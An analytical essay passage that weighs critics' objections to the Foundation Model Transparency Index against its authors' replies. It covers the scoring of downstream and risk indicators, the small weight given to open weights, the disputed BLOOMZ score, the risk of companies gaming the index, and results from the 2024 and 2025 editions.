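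GPT-4 earned 21 of its 48 points in the downstream domain, which the critics say grades companies as service providers. They think such a rating would be extremely useful to customers but should be labeled as a rating of service providers. Bommasani and colleagues don't really dispute this description. They say they score developers on their practices and included release and use on purpose. The public also can't otherwise find out how a company enforces its rules, so removing those questions would only make the index narrower. The critics have a better case against the index's name, which suggests that it rates models.

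They also object that writing about possible harm is not transparency, and compare it to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The comparison fits two of the seven Risks indicators, which give credit for describing and demonstrating risks. The other five concern evaluations, and a gun company would be more transparent if it published how often its guns misfire.

The evaluation indicators have a different problem because they partly reward developers for running tests. A developer that never tested its model for trustworthiness and doesn't say so gets the same zero as one that tested it and kept the results secret. The critics add that there is no agreed way to test a language model for trustworthiness. Only Cohere and AI21 Labs earned both Trustworthiness points, which they did by using HELM, a benchmark from Liang's own center at Stanford.

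### What weights and data are worth

Researchers can test a downloadable model, but they mostly have to take the company's word about a closed one. The critics therefore consider the release of weights and training data the two most fundamental matters, and they calculate that the index gives them 3 points out of 100, one for full access to the model and two for access to the data. Lambert first wrote that the index did not reward releasing weights at all, then acknowledged the point for full access in a revised version and apologized for the oversight.

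The index's authors replied to the critics that releasing weights earns points on six indicators:

- full access to the model
- a procedure for granting outsiders access
- the ability to query the model
- a system of version numbers
- a change log
- a policy on retiring old versions

The critics answered that GPT-4 met all of these except full access, and the score tables confirm this. For example, OpenAI earned the point for an access procedure with an application form for researchers, published criteria and a stated wait of four to six weeks.

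GPT-4 is an unusually favorable comparison for the critics, though. All three open developers met all six indicators. Among the closed developers, OpenAI met five, Google four, Cohere and AI21 Labs three each, Anthropic two, Amazon one and Inflection none. The closed developers therefore averaged 2.6, which gave the open developers an average advantage of 3.4 points, between the critics' figure of one and the authors' figure of six.

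The index still gives only a small reward for releasing weights, data and code, and Bommasani and colleagues concede in their results that such release "may be significantly underweighted in terms of its broader transparency effects". A modest change in weight would have altered the top of the ranking. If the three indicators for full model access and data access counted double, Hugging Face would have 56 points, Meta 55, Stability AI 50 and OpenAI 48, which would put all three open developers ahead of every closed one.

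The scores for Stable Diffusion 2 are the clearest evidence that the index measures documentation more than access. Although the model and its training data were free to download, Stability AI got no point for the model's size, which anyone with the weights can work out, and none for the sources of the data. The scorers wanted a written statement of each. One reason to require this is that a journalist or a customer can't learn much from a file of weights. But outsiders can more easily verify written statements about an open model, and the index gives a claim the same point whether or not they can check it.

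Giving more weight to releases would not fix every problem, because people cannot learn from a downloaded model what its data workers earned or how the developer decided to release it. An index that mostly rewarded making models downloadable would measure openness, and readers would learn little from the results about how Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI differ.

### The case of BLOOMZ

The critics gave BLOOMZ 85%, down from 87% in their first version, compared with 53 in the index. They complain that the index credited the model to Hugging Face, which supplied only four of the BLOOMZ paper's 19 authors, and ignored much of the project's documentation.

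Under the index's rule on explicit pointers, a developer gets no credit if it fails to link to a key outside document. But the critics say that BLOOMZ's documentation links, at the start, to the paper that names the owner of the training hardware. If so, BLOOMZ should have received the point for disclosing the owner. The scorers gave BLOOMZ the point for the type and number of chips, so they had evidently found some description of the hardware.

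Bommasani and colleagues have a better defense where the documents describe BLOOM. They argue that a model's documentation doesn't automatically apply to its descendants, a problem they call "documentation transience". This is sensible, because further training can change what data a model has seen and how much energy it has used. But it doesn't explain the zero on the hardware owner indicator, since the paper the critics cite is about BLOOMZ itself. The team also often cited the BLOOM paper when scoring BLOOMZ, so they did apply some facts about BLOOM to its descendant.

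The rule made the choice of model important. The critics say BLOOM was the project's real flagship, built specifically to show how to develop a model transparently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that, besides the work on its data's creators and its environmental impact, BLOOM had partial documentation of its data's copyright and license status and of the personal information in the data. BLOOMZ scored zero on the indicators for all five of these topics. BLOOM might have scored worse on other indicators, but two extra points would have put Hugging Face ahead of Meta.

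Some of the critics' claims are wrong or overstated. BLOOMZ earned six of the seven points for Data Labor, including those for disclosing its workers' wages and locations, but Lambert's first version said it lost those two. The revised version drops that passage, although a later sentence still refers to it. BLOOMZ also earned six of the ten points for Data, more than any other model, although the critics say the scorers marked it as not sharing details of its data.

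The figure of 85 must depend heavily on leaving out questions or counting inapplicable ones as met, because overlooked documents alone can't account for it. BLOOMZ missed 47 indicators, and 14 of these are about risks, mitigations and trustworthiness, where the critics mainly object to the questions. If those 14 stayed at zero, BLOOMZ could reach 85 out of 100 only by gaining 32 of the other 33 points, including most of those for feedback summaries, government inquiries and usage by region. Under the index's own rules, BLOOMZ probably deserved a few more points than it got, which would have changed who came first but left it far below 85.

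### Questions for companies with customers

Many downstream questions assume that a developer runs a service and can see how customers use it. Hugging Face could not see how people used BLOOMZ, and the critics add that secretly monitoring those who had downloaded the model would have been a serious breach of trust.

The critics also claim that the index scores corporate terms of service as transparent and open licenses as opaque. BigScience released BLOOMZ under a RAIL license, which lets people use a model freely except for certain prohibited purposes. They say this license covers who may use the model and how the model may behave, yet BLOOMZ got no point for either. They count at least seven points wrongly lost over licensing. But BLOOMZ did get the points for having a license and for listing permitted and prohibited uses, so the scorers did not ignore open licenses altogether.

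The critics' complaint about user data is weaker. They count more than ten questions that presume a provider stores and sells user data, and say BLOOMZ failed seven of ten. But the User Data Protection subdomain has only three indicators, and BLOOMZ met two of them. The critics must also be counting questions on other matters, such as monitoring and usage statistics.

The authors' general reply is that a developer can earn the point by stating that it doesn't engage in a practice that an indicator covers. They told the critics, for instance, that a developer would get credit for disclosing that it does not store or sell user data. The indicator definitions only partly support this reply. BLOOMZ missed 19 downstream indicators, and ten of them, including monitoring, enforcement of the usage policy and compensation for harm, can explicitly be met with such a statement. The definitions for market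 sectors, people affected, usage reports and usage by region instead require a meaningful estimate or summary, which the maker of a freely downloadable model usually can't provide.

BLOOMZ's makers could therefore have raised its score from 53 to 63 with about ten sentences saying what they did not do. The index is thus less unfair to open models than the critics suggest, but a developer can also gain ten points without revealing much.

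### Gaming and cover

The critics cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. They predict that companies will hire staff to write something about every item on the list, whether or not it is informative. Large companies can afford this and small research groups can't, so the critics call the index a "pay-to-win game". A company could then use a good score to look transparent without having changed anything important.

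Bommasani and colleagues list the same dangers in their paper. They write that a developer could game the index by explaining that it doesn't share certain information, or by adding minor details on the easiest indicators. They also warn that companies may use transparency as a shield against regulation, and recommend reading the index alongside other measures of conduct. The critics accuse them of raising these objections and then ignoring them. This is somewhat unfair, because the paper tells lawmakers plainly that disclosure rules can't replace rules about wages or emissions. But a warning in a long paper does little to change how companies or newspapers use a ranking. Lambert reports that Longpre, who co-wrote the index, privately acknowledged flaws in the method and said the team had preferred to act on transparency anyway.

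The critics' argument about regulation is less persuasive. Their first version said that adopting the index as law would be a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which the industry would in effect write its own rules. The revised version drops the phrase but still says the index is based on the idea that companies should not have to disclose anything commercially harmful. The indicators contradict this, because they include model size, data sources, hardware and training compute, which are among the things companies most want to keep secret. The critics can fairly say, though, that a company could refuse to disclose all of these and still come third, as OpenAI did.

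### The later editions

Two later editions provide some evidence on these criticisms.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Range | Source of the information | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12–54 | Researchers' search | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33–85 | Companies' reports | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 14–95 | Companies' reports, or researchers' search where a company filed none | Revised 100 |

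The rise in the average score in 2024 and its fall in 2025 can't by themselves establish that transparency changed in the same way, though *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* does interpret the latest result as a decline in transparency. Leaving out Cohere and Inflection, which did not return in 2024, raises the 2023 average from 37 to 39. In 2025 the team changed many of the questions, raised the standard for earning a point, and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The two lowest scorers that year, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, got 14 points each, and without them the average would have been about 45. The rest of the fall reflects both harder questions and real changes in disclosure, and separating the two would require scoring the same companies on the same questions.

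The companies' reports in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* resolve the complaint about overlooked documents, because developers could point to the evidence themselves. They could also include the kind of denials that BLOOMZ's developers had never thought to publish. The highest score, 85, went to StarCoder, an openly released model from BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. The questions were the same as in 2023, so an open research project could evidently do very well on them when its developers submitted a report. This suggests that the 2023 method had underrated BLOOMZ.

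The same results count against the prediction that big companies would use their money to get the top scores. In 2024 the start-up AI21 Labs scored 75, OpenAI 49 and Amazon 41. IBM's 95 in 2025 shows that a large company can score very high if it wants to, but most apparently did not try very hard. The reports don't rule out gaming, since some of the 2024 gains came from simple denials.

The 2025 revision directly addresses the problem of trivial points. It combines input types, output types, components, size and architecture into one indicator, and a developer must disclose all five to earn the point. GPT-4 earned two points for those items in 2023 and would have earned none under the new rule. The revision does much less to increase the credit for releasing a model. Open weights still earn a single point of their own, and Meta, whose flagship model was still available to download, scored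 31.
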